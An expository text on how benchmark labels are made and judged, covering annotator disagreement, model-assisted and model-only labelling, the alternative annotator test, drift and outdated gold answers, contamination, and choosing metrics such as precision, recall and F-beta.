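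Benchmarks normally divide items between training and test sets at random, so most writers contribute to both. Geva and colleagues instead tested BERT on questions from five groups of five writers, each time leaving that group's questions out of the training data. Accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Results were mixed on two other benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and MNLI.

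Geva and colleagues also tested whether the unseen writers' questions were simply harder. They took the most prolific writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's questions into the training set. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so much of the difficulty had come from unfamiliar writing habits. On MNLI, which has 380 writers and over 400,000 items, the scores barely changed. They recommend using different writers for the training and test sets, which requires recording who wrote each item.

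These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because they used small models trained on each benchmark's own items. But when a current model does the labelling, examples in its prompt can still pass on annotators' habits. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models rate summaries from SummEval for consistency with the original article. The human annotators had given 89% of the summaries the top mark, while most of the models gave it to about 30%. When they added four rated examples to the prompt, the models' marks moved closer to the human pattern. Adding examples therefore raises agreement with the annotators, whether or not their marks were too generous.

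### Merging five judgements

Suppose five people label "Somebody should pay this guy a visit" and give their reasons.

| Annotator | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | Threat | Noticed a reply that gave the man's home address |
| B | Threat | Takes "pay a visit" as a hint at violence |
| C | No threat | Often hears the phrase used harmlessly |
| D | No threat | Forgot to open the thread |
| E | No threat | Thinks the writer wants a journalist to call on him |

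A majority vote gives the comment the gold label "no threat". The label doesn't record the size of the majority, so the comment looks as clear-cut as one on which all five annotators agreed. The vote also ignores the annotators' reasons, so D's oversight cancels out A's discovery. The label also depends on which annotators are on the panel. If 40% of all suitable annotators would call the comment a threat, about 32% of panels of five would give it the gold label "threat".

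In adjudication, A can point out the address. D then switches to "threat", which becomes the gold label. This makes better use of the evidence, but releasing only the final label discards the original votes and C's unrefuted objection. The outcome may also depend on who argues most forcefully or who has the final say.

Adjudication can remove difficult items. Kunilovskaya and colleagues began with 61 papers for their human-labelled set and kept 41. They dropped papers if a third annotator couldn't settle how many annotation tasks there were, or if at least two annotators found more than three tasks that were hard to separate. This was a reasonable way to get clear reference labels, but the papers used to test the model were probably easier than those in the full audit.

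If the team keeps all five judgements, it can report that 40% of the panel saw a threat. The comment then has no single correct label, so a developer needs a metric that doesn't depend on one. A system that labels the comment a threat is wrong under the majority vote, right under the adjudicated label, and in agreement with two of the five annotators.

Adjudication suits prescriptive labels because people can use the guidelines to settle disagreements. Röttger and colleagues point out that merging descriptive labels defeats the purpose of surveying different beliefs. A team that releases the individual votes should add a short reason wherever adjudication changed the result.

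### Labels that a model suggests or filters

Some teams have a model propose each label and ask a person to approve or correct it. This saves time, but it changes the question the person answers from "Is this a threat?" to "Is this answer acceptable?" A tired checker can approve everything, and two checkers who do so will agree on every item, so their agreement is no longer evidence that the labels are reliable. When the task is to mark spans of text, checkers may also overlook anything the model failed to propose.

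A team can measure this influence by having people label a random sample without seeing the suggestions. If they find many more threats than the checkers approved, the suggestions are shaping the labels.

A model can also decide which existing labels to keep. Plum, Bernardy and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?*, used this approach to build judgeWEL, a dataset of names and dates in Luxembourgish:

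1. They took sentences from Luxembourgish Wikipedia and looked up each linked article in Wikidata, a database of facts. If Wikidata listed the subject as a human, for example, they labelled the linked words as a person.
2. A small language model and a script for finding dates added labels that this had missed, which gave them 74,710 labelled sentences.
3. They asked a larger model, GPT-5-mini, to keep a sentence only if all its labels were correct and complete. This cost about $25 and left a final dataset of 28,866 sentences.

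Two native speakers also judged 500 of the sentences, taking six hours each. They agreed on 414 (kappa 0.66), then resolved their disagreements. GPT-5-mini's labels matched their final decisions on 405 (kappa 0.62).

By that overall measure, the model was nearly as consistent as a second person. But of the sentences the people approved, it rejected every one that contained a "miscellaneous" name, meaning one that wasn't a person, place or organisation. The finished test set has 1,251 person names and only 13 miscellaneous ones, so a system could fail on all 13 and hardly lower its overall score. Another model in the comparison, Gemma-3-27B, rejected all 60 sentences that were correctly left unlabelled because they contained no names, apparently treating the lack of labels as a mistake.

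The people had approved 182 of the 500 sentences, and Plum and colleagues added these to the test set, where they make up 6% of the 3,051 sentences. A score on judgeWEL therefore mostly measures agreement with an automatic process. Standard language models trained on judgeWEL reached F1 scores of around 0.9 on a separate set of news articles that people had labelled by hand, which is independent evidence that the process works well for common names.

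### Crowd workers who use a model

A dataset can contain labels produced by a model without the dataset's makers knowing. Zhu and Rzeszotarski list inappropriate use of AI among the faults on the annotators' side, citing a 2023 study of crowd workers by Veselovsky and colleagues. They add that the use may be innocent, since a worker who has to find "good chatbot outputs" might think that consulting a chatbot is part of the job.

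Workers who secretly use a model undermine the reason for hiring several people, which is to get independent judgements. If three out of five workers paste each comment into the same model and copy its answer, that answer wins every majority vote. Agreement goes up because three of the labels come from one source. A developer who later tests the same model on these labels will get a misleadingly high score, because the majority labels are the model's own answers.

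Clear instructions about whether workers may use AI prevent honest misunderstandings, but they don't stop people who ignore them. A team that can't rule out unauthorised AI use should say so in the provenance record. Recording the date of the work also helps, since labels made in 2015 can't have come from a chatbot released in the 2020s.

### Testing whether a model can replace a person

Other teams openly use a model as the only annotator, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues did for 2,667 annotation tasks. To justify this, a team needs evidence that the model labels about as well as another person would. A high correlation with the majority vote isn't enough, because no single person matches the majority perfectly and it's unclear what score to require.

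Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to compare the model with people directly. At least three people label the same random sample, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The test has six steps:

1. **Leave one person out.** With three annotators, the team sets aside A and keeps the labels of B and C.
2. **Compare A and the model on each item.** Each scores the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label. If B and C both chose "threat", a model that did the same scores 1, and A scores 0 for "no threat". If B and C disagree, the model and A both score 0.5. For numerical ratings, the score depends on the distance from the remaining annotators' ratings.
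3. **Count how often each did at least as well as the other.** Ties count for both, so the two shares can add up to more than 1.
4. **Allow for cost.** A model is much cheaper than a person, so the team subtracts an allowance, ε, from the person's share. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model wins if its share is significantly greater than the result.
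5. **Repeat for every annotator.** Each comparison is another chance of a lucky win, so the team applies a statistical correction for multiple tests.
6. **Calculate the winning rate.** This is the share of annotators whom the model beat. It passes at 0.5 or more.

The condition in step 4 is:

model's share > person's share − ε

Here is an invented result for three crowd workers and 100 comments, with ε set to 0.1:

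| Person left out | Model at least as good | Person at least as good | Does the model win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.80 | Yes |
| B | 0.79 | 0.89 | No |
| C | 0.86 | 0.78 | Yes |

The winning rate is 2/3, so the model passes. Without the allowance, none of the differences would be statistically significant, the winning rate would be 0 and the model would fail. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, almost every model failed when ε was below 0.05, and almost every model passed when it was above 0.3. A pass is therefore hard to interpret without the value of ε and the reason for choosing it.

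They tried six models on ten datasets, two of which included images that only four of the models could process. The table shows how many passed without any examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Relationship between two words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Emotional support in replies to queer youth | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
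| Framing | Framing of climate news | 4 trained | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Opinions on aspects of restaurants | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts | Quality of prompts | 13 trained | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Star ratings of restaurants | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | Features of skin lesions | 6 trained | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

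With four examples in the prompt, two models also passed on SummEval, which left MT-Bench as the only dataset where no model passed. The models were from 2024, such as GPT-4o, so the table is a poor guide to which tasks a current model can label.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a revised method. The original requires the same people to label every item, which often doesn't happen in crowdsourcing. The new test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. The model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, for example, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56. The model passes if, with 95% confidence, any drop in alpha is smaller than this limit.

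They applied the test to 201 combinations of a model and a dataset of text, images, audio or video. Models passed in 35.3% of cases when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. Counting a pass with any of up to five prompting methods raised the figure to 47.3%, though some of the extra passes may be due to luck. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of 20 datasets by this second count.

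The dataset still mattered more than the model. All the models passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets. On one of these, a text dataset called Loneliness, people agreed almost perfectly (alpha 0.90). With the step-by-step prompt, replacing one person with a model lowered alpha to 0.61 at best.

### What a pass leaves open

A model can pass the original test without ever finding what the team is looking for. Suppose 5 of 100 comments are threats and three crowd workers label every comment correctly. A model that labels every comment "no threat" ties with each worker on 95 comments and loses on 5. The difference of 0.05 is significantly smaller than an allowance of 0.1, so the model passes with a perfect winning rate of 1. Calderon and colleagues offer a version that gives rare labels more weight, which teams looking for rare cases should use. The revised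 test would reject this model because it corrects for chance and makes no allowance when people agree perfectly.

A pass also doesn't show that the labels are right. Both tests measure the model against people, so neither can detect mistakes that the model and the people share. If the social-work students in Chicago had been the panel, a model that also ignored hand gestures could have passed. Weak annotators are also easier to match. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model answering at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

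Some evidence suggests that the revised test tracks accuracy when people are good at the task. Omar and colleagues checked it on a set of photographs with known labels, where the average annotator was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine model and prompt combinations that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But classifying photographs is much less subjective than judging threats, so this is weaker support for using the test on comments.

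A model can match a panel of annotators as a whole without matching every group within it. Omar and colleagues tested this on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. Four models passed when compared with the whole pool of annotators, but when the researchers ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed with Latinx annotators.

Results don't carry over from one question to another either, even within one dataset. In LGBTeen, every model that Calderon and colleagues tested passed when judging whether a reply was sensitive, but all failed on four of the other nine qualities.

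Both tests measure whether a model can replace one person, but most benchmarks use several. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A model that is right 85% of the time would be more accurate than any one of them, but replacing all three with it would make the labels less accurate, even if the model had legitimately passed the test.

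### The record a machine label needs

Kunilovskaya and colleagues call for reporting standards for models that label data, covering the exact model and version, the prompt and decision rules, the text the model received, its settings and the checks on its labels. The date should be reported too, because a company can change a model without changing its name. Plum and colleagues warn that a model's judgements can vary with the prompt, the settings and the version of the service.

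Suppose the team with 6,000 comments on news videos used a model to label 20,000 more. Its record might look like this:

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role | Sole annotator. People corrected none of the labels. |
| Model | Developer, full model name and dated version number |
| Prompt | Full text attached, including guidelines version 1.2 and four labelled examples |
| Input | One comment per request, with its whole thread |
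| Settings | Temperature 0 (the least random setting); one answer per comment |
| Date | 2 and 3 November 2026 |
| Human check | Three moderators independently labelled a random 300 comments without seeing the model's answers. Their alpha was 0.61. |
| Result | Passed the alternative annotator test with a winning rate of 0.67 (ε = 0.2, because the moderators are experts). Found 21 of the 30 comments that most moderators called threats. |
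| Failures | The model refused to label 14 comments, and a moderator labelled them instead. |

The count of threats is included because the winning rate could hide those nine misses. The entry on input matters because a model that receives only part of a text may label it differently. In Kunilovskaya and colleagues' comparison, some models received whole papers and others only selected sections, so ability alone doesn't explain the difference in their scores.

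If people corrected some of the model's labels, each item should show both the model's answer and the final one. The team should also save the model's original answers, because the developer may withdraw that version of the model and nobody could then rerun the prompt on it.

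## When the text was written and labelled: how benchmarks go out of date

A gold label that was correct when an annotator gave it can be wrong a few years later. Even if every label stays correct, a benchmark's texts can stop resembling what people write. To judge either risk, a reader needs to know when people wrote the texts, when annotators labelled them, and when a developer used the benchmark to test a system.

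### Three dates behind one year

People usually refer to a dataset by the year of its release, which may not be the year its text was written or labelled. CoNLL-2003 is a benchmark for finding names in news articles. Almost all its test articles date from December 1996, and developers were still comparing systems on them about 20 years after the benchmark's release.

A recently released benchmark can also contain an outdated answer. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about the rules that Australian clinicians must follow. One question was about the minimum length of preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. The benchmark's official answer, 10 years or until age 21, came from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had cut the 10 years to 5 in 2020. Nineteen models gave the current answer and were marked wrong.

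That answer was already out of date when Epstein wrote the question, so it was wrong from the start. But a reader who knew only that the benchmark came out in 2026 would have had no reason to suspect this. A program rechecks that the sentence supporting each answer still appears in its source, but it can't detect when a newer guideline has replaced that source.

The gaps between writing, labelling and use cause different problems. If annotators work long after people wrote the texts, they may misread old slang or apply later standards. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, warn that such labels may be anachronistic. Correct answers may change between labelling and use, and a long gap between writing and use makes the texts less like current ones.

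### Changes in the texts and changes in the labels

Drift is change over time in the texts, or in the correct labels for them, after a team has built a dataset. If x is a text and y is a label, the probability of meeting that text with that label as the correct one is:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x) is how common text x is, and P(y|x) is the probability that label y is correct for it. P(y|x) is close to 0 or 1 when annotators apply a clear rule, and is the share of people who would choose y when annotators give their own views.

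P(x), the distribution of input texts, changes when people write about new topics or use new names and slang. A collection of comments from 2020 won't mention a politician who became known in 2025 or use teenagers' latest slang for a beating. The old comments still have the right labels, but a good score on them is weaker evidence that a system can handle new comments.

P(y|x) changes when the same text needs a different label. Suppose a platform's policy covered only explicit threats in 2020 and the company adds veiled threats in 2026. The label for "Somebody should pay this guy a visit" then changes from "no threat" to "threat". A new law, a revised diagnosis or an election result can change other labels in the same way. Labels can also change because words take on new meanings. If a gang adopts "pay a visit" as its usual term for a shooting, the comment may count as a threat even under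 the old policy.

A change in prevalence isn't enough to establish which of these has happened. Luu and colleagues collected tweets by US politicians and found more than two Republican tweets for every Democratic one in 2015, but the reverse by 2020. Democrats may just have tweeted more. The link between text and label probably changed as well, since an attack on the president was more likely to come from a Republican in 2015, under Obama, and from a Democrat in 2020, under Trump.

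### A design that tells them apart

A team can separate the two kinds of drift by labelling both old and new texts under both old and new rules. Here are invented results for one unchanged system, tested on 1,000 comments from each year:

| System's accuracy | 2020 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 comments | 90% | 82% |
| 2026 comments | 85% | 70% |

If the team compared only the original benchmark with a completely new one, it would see accuracy fall from 90% to 70% without knowing why. The other two cells show that new comments alone lower accuracy by 5 points and new rules alone lower it by 8. The remaining 7 points come from combining the two. For instance, people may now write more veiled threats, which count only under the new rules.

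If most of the loss came from the rules, the team could relabel its old comments. Relabelling wouldn't help if most of it came from the comments, so the team would have to collect new ones.

The same pool of annotators should label all four cells, with old and new comments mixed together. Otherwise, a change of staff could look like drift. The team should also compare the new labels for 2020 comments under 2020 rules with the original gold labels. If they differ much, today's annotators aren't applying the old rules as their predecessors did. Annotators should see each comment's date, so that they don't give old slang its current meaning. The sample also has to be large enough, because with only 100 comments per year, a 5-point difference could easily be chance.

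### How much scores fall as data age

Luu and colleagues measured drift on eight tasks, each with at least five years of data. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on labelled examples from one period and tested it on examples from another. For each comparison they kept the test set fixed and varied the age of the training data, so that they wouldn't mistake a harder test year for drift.

The losses varied by task. Models lost an average of 7.7 points of F1 for each period between training and test data when identifying a politician's party from a tweet, but 0.3 points when predicting the star rating of a Yelp review. The periods differed in length between tasks, so these rates aren't strictly comparable.

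On political tweets from 2020, a model trained on labelled tweets from the same year scored 78.0, while one trained on labelled tweets from 2015 scored 48.4. First training the second model on unlabelled 2020 tweets raised its score only to 50.8. This hints that the link between text and label had changed more than the language had, though Luu and colleagues did not try to separate the two changes.

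Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, came closer to doing so, because they labelled new texts under the old rules. They collected articles that the same news agency, Reuters, published from 5 to 7 December 2020, and labelled the names in the style of the 2003 benchmark. They mixed in articles from the old test set to check that they were following that style. Their labels for those articles matched the original ones with an F1 score of 95.5 out of 100.

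They then tested more than 20 systems, all trained on the original data. One older system's F1 score was 20% lower on the 2020 articles than on the 1996 ones. Scores for RoBERTa and T5, two newer families of language model, barely fell, and their larger versions scored slightly higher on the 2020 articles.

Liu and Ritter found little sign that the older systems' losses came from years of tuning on the same test set, which could have fitted systems to its peculiarities. Each point gained on the old test set went with a gain of about 2.7 points on the new one. When Liu and Ritter divided the old articles into new training and test sets, which they did only once, most systems did no worse than before.

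The age of the pretraining text, which a system learns from before seeing any labels, mattered more. The original ELMo, a 2018 language model trained on news from 2007 to 2011, lost 5.7%, while a version that Liu and Ritter trained on news from 2016 to 2019 lost only 1.4%. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) is consistent with this. It reports dramatic deterioration in models that started with random word representations, but not on every task in pretrained models.

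These models are all obsolete, but drift still affects current ones. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on texts from different years. With newer texts, the models' scores fell on a task about scientific citations but rose on questions about news articles.

Thomas and colleagues also tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, and found that older test data gave worse predictions of how a model would do next. Using only the latest year's score, instead of the average of all earlier years, reduced the average prediction error by about a third. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled as the test data aged from one month to twelve. If every item in a benchmark is dated, developers can use the recent items separately and see a trend that a single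 average over many years would hide.

Other recent work has found little drift. *Drift Happens* (2026) found that the performance of five text classifiers on scientific papers from arXiv fell by only 2.5% to 2.8%. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark for finding documents that answer programmers' questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications. LangChain's own collection of documents shrank by 67% between October 2024 and October 2025, but 202 of the 203 questions still had full support in the wider set of documents because other projects now covered the same material.

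The ranking of 14 search systems also stayed much the same. Only one of the 91 pairs of systems changed order when ranked by how many relevant documents they found, though about one in seven did when ranked by whether the documents covered every part of an answer. In both years a language model judged which documents were relevant, so these results depend on its judgements.

### Gold answers that have expired

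Factual questions are the clearest example of how labels can go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five benchmarks of factual knowledge. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change, then searched the web for the current answers in July 2025. One benchmark still gave China as the world's most populous country, though India has since overtaken it.

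The last column of the table multiplies the first two, to estimate how much of each whole benchmark had expired.

| Benchmark | Questions whose answers can change | Of these, gold answer outdated | Share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
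| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The high figures in the third column therefore apply to a small part of each benchmark. They are probably also too high, because only about 90% of the search answers were accurate in a manual check, and a wrong search answer can make a valid gold answer look outdated. The comparison also can't distinguish gold answers that expired from those that were wrong from the start.

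The BoolQ figure is especially doubtful. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the search results on 78% of the changeable questions, while the gold answers matched on only 36%. At least 42% of the model's answers should therefore have been up to date but in conflict with the gold answer. Jiang and colleagues report 17%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Even a few outdated answers can matter when systems have similar scores. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that conflicted with the gold answer on 23% of the questions whose answers can change over time, or about 4.5% of the whole benchmark.

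Outdated gold answers can also lower a model's score when the model improves. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of models trained on newer medical knowledge. On lung-cancer questions with outdated gold answers, every updated model scored below the original. A developer who relied on those scores would have rejected all the updates.

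Conversely, a model with outdated knowledge can look better than it is. One of Epstein's questions concerned a vaccine recommendation that had recently changed. All 28 models got it wrong, and 25 of them gave the earlier rule, which would have been correct under the old answer. When Epstein supplied the text of the current rule, all 28 answered correctly. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions whose answers had changed over the years, and they also did better on the older knowledge.

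An old answer can still be right. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and if the aim is to test reading, the right answer is the one in the passage, even if the facts have since changed. For factual questions, a team can avoid ambiguity by stating the date the answer applies to.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, dated the labels of 1,913 claims that models had made in answer to questions in Japanese. For example, the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money is labelled false as of 15 February 2026. If the law changed, that label would still be correct for its date. The answers to 46% of the questions could change. Niwa and colleagues found no such date for the gold labels in any of the 14 earlier benchmarks they compared.

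A developer also has to tell the system which date to use. Adding the date to the prompt significantly changed the scores of three of the six models in at least one test, by up to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What dates can show about contamination

Contamination means test items appeared in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce the answer to a question it couldn't otherwise solve, so its score may overstate how well it will do on new questions.

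If a model's training data end in June 2025 and someone first writes a question in September 2025, the model can't have memorised that question. The training data may still include the article it was based on or a similar question from an old exam. The risk of contamination depends on when any version of the item first appeared, so putting a question from 2015 in a benchmark released in 2026 doesn't reduce that risk.

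The dates of the texts and labels can lead to different conclusions about what a model could have trained on. In the invented dataset of video comments, people wrote the comments between March and August 2025, and annotators labelled them in November. Training data collected up to the end of September could include the comments but not their labels. A model trained on that data might handle the language of those discussions unusually well, but it couldn't have copied the gold labels.

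This reasoning also needs a reliable date for the model, covering every stage of training. Liu and Ritter could rule out that the systems they tested had been trained on their December 2020 articles, because the collections of text used for training were older. They couldn't find the exact period that many of these collections covered, so they relied on publication dates. Those dates were enough to exclude later articles, but not to establish how old the training texts were.

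A training date also rules out nothing if the model can search the web during the test. When Epstein gave ten models web access, all improved, to between 84% and 95%. Scores with web access are a fair measure of a product with a search function, but not of what the model knows.

When an item is older than the end of training, contamination is possible but not proven. Developers sometimes look for it by comparing scores on older and newer items. Lower scores on the newer items could result from contamination of the older ones or from drift. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), for instance, includes ten questions from a 2021 guideline that is comparatively well represented in training data, as a control for its 150 questions from other guidelines. But the 2021 guideline also covers more general material, so better scores on those ten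 questions wouldn't necessarily be due to memorization.

Keeping items private helps protect a benchmark regardless of the model's dates. Epstein published 30 questions and withheld 112. The models did slightly worse on the published ones (68.3%, against 72.0%), so there was no sign that publication had helped them, though Epstein notes that this isn't a proper test of contamination. However, each run of the test sends the private items to the model's provider. Epstein blocked providers from collecting the data for the first 25 models, but the service used for the last three had no such setting for individual requests. A careful record would therefore include the date each private item was first sent outside the team.

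### Refreshing a benchmark or keeping it fixed

If a team never changes a benchmark, scores from different years remain comparable, but they may become less and less relevant to current use. If the team replaces the texts or labels, a higher score may only mean that the new edition is easier. *ChurnBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on changing business data, freezes the data at a chosen time during each run. It trades some realism for results that others can reproduce exactly.

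The work needed to refresh a benchmark depends on what has changed. If only the correct answer has changed, a team can rescore its saved answers. Epstein did this for the rheumatic fever question, and every model's score rose or fell by 0.7 points. But Epstein had also tested the models with the 2017 text of the rule in the prompt. Rescoring could not fix those results, because the models had answered from the wrong input.

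Changes to the questions themselves are harder to handle. Epstein turned nine free-text questions into multiple choice because the scoring had rejected correct answers that were worded differently. Every model's score rose, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Anyone who compared the two versions without knowing about the change could have mistaken the increase for progress. Epstein's release history lists which versions have comparable scores.

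A team can compare scores from two editions of a benchmark by running the same system on both. Suppose system A scored 80% on the 2024 edition and system B scores 78% on the 2026 edition. If A scores 71% on the 2026 edition, B is 7 points ahead on current material, even though its score is lower than A's 2024 score. This comparison works only if A is still available, so the team should run several systems on both editions when it releases the new one.

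For most purposes, it is best to keep the old edition unchanged and publish new ones beside it, with a version number and dates for every item. Developers can use the old edition to follow progress over the years and the newest one to choose a system. Kuissi and colleagues found small changes in ranking, which suggests that a refresh need not overturn earlier comparisons, at least over one year.

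Not every item needs checking equally often. Díaz and colleagues recommend publishing a maintenance plan, and the scale in *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) could help a team write one. Its 12 levels give the time until an answer is likely to change, from within an hour to never. The chemical symbol for gold belongs at "never", while the name of the US president usually changes every few years. Some questions move along the scale. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but stays the same between them.

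Piryani and colleagues had a language model assign the levels, which matched human judgements for 76% of a sample of 240 questions. That is accurate enough to help plan reviews, but not to exempt any answer from review permanently. For labels that depend on a policy or guideline, a team should also recheck the affected items whenever a new version comes out, however recently it last reviewed them.

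## Why the labels were made: intended use, and recall versus precision

Even when a benchmark's labels are correct and up to date, a developer can choose the wrong system if the metric suits a different use. A hospital that removes patients' names from medical records before sharing them needs high recall, because a reader may recognise a patient from one missed name, whereas wrongly deleting an ordinary word only makes the record a little harder to read. A platform that automatically bans accounts for threats needs high precision, because each false alarm punishes an innocent person, while other users can still report threats the software misses.

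In screening, missing a true case is usually a more serious error than raising a false alarm. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the examples of overlooking a cancer and letting someone carry a bomb onto a plane. Lawyers who search a company's files for evidence also fear misses most. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) notes that their keyword searches are therefore very broad, whereas researchers who collect hate speech tend to choose keywords that bring in few harmless posts.

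### How the costs set the threshold

Many systems give each item a probability and flag the item if that probability reaches a threshold the developer chooses. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability that a comment is a threat, C_FP the harm from a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the harm from a miss (a false negative).

1. Flagging the comment is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − *p*) × C_FP.
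2. Ignoring the comment is a mistake only if it is a threat, so the expected cost of ignoring it is *p* × C_FN.
3. Flagging is at least as good as ignoring when (1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN.
4. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

flag if *p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05, so the system should flag some comments that are probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the similar example of a bank that refuses a large card payment although the payment is most likely legitimate. If a false alarm is 20 times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so a team doesn't have to quantify the harm of a missed threat, only decide roughly how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one.

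The formula assumes that correct decisions have no cost, which isn't quite true if a moderator reads every flagged comment, because real threats take time to read too. If reading a comment has a cost of 1 and missing a threat has a cost of 20, the system should flag a comment when 20*p* is at least 1, so the threshold is exactly 0.05. The formula also assumes that the probabilities are accurate. If they aren't, but the system still ranks comments in roughly the right order, a simple alternative described by Ling and Sheng is to try different thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

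### Choosing a metric that matches the costs

The same costs should decide which metric a benchmark reports. Here are invented results for two systems on 1,000 comments, 100 of which are threats:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats found | 60 | 90 |
| Threats missed | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms | 10 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 and a false alarm 1 | 810 | 290 |
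| Total cost if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 20 | 240 | 1,810 |

System B is much better for sending possible threats to a moderator, and System A is much better for banning accounts. System A ranks higher on accuracy, the share of all comments a system labels correctly, whatever the use. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain that accuracy gives equal weight to a miss and a false alarm, though the two are rarely equally harmful. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, ICML and FAccT (a conference on fairness and accountability).

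The F-beta score combines precision and recall into one number and lets the user give one of them more weight:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Beta (β) expresses how important recall is relative to precision. When β is 1, they have equal weight, which gives the F1 score. A β of 2 favours recall, and a β of 0.5 favours precision.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
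| F0.5 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| F2 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The formula is easier to relate to costs when we write it with counts:

F_β = (1 + β²) × found / ((1 + β²) × found + β² × missed + false alarms)

In the Fβ score, each miss has β² times the weight of a false alarm, so in F2 one miss counts as much as four false alarms. A team that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm would need a β of about 4.5, the square root of 20.

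Even with the right β, the score does not measure the total harm from errors, because it compares the errors with the number of threats found. Suppose one system finds 50 of 100 threats with no false alarms, while another finds 90 with 50 false alarms. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the first system does less harm (50 errors against 60), but its F1 score is lower (0.67 against 0.75). A team that knows how harmful each kind of error is should add up the harm instead.

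Some teams can act on only a limited number of results. If moderators have time to read only 50 comments a day, the metric to use under Flores and colleagues' scheme is precision among the 50 highest-ranked comments. Errors further down the list don't matter, because nobody will read that far.

### Precision falls when threats are rare

A metric can suit the intended use and still mislead if threats are much more common in the test set than in real life. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments. The table shows the results for 10,000 comments from a test set and 10,000 from a live stream.

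| | Test set, 30% threats | Live stream, 1% threats |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3,000 | 100 |
| Threats found | 2,700 | 90 |
| Harmless comments | 7,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 350 | 495 |
| Precision | 2,700 / 3,050 = 88.5% | 90 / 585 = 15.4% |

The classifier is exactly as good at telling threats from harmless comments in both columns. Precision falls because the live stream contains far more harmless comments for each threat. In general:

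precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The classifier would keep its precision of 88.5% in the live stream only if its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags, fell from 5% to about 0.12%.

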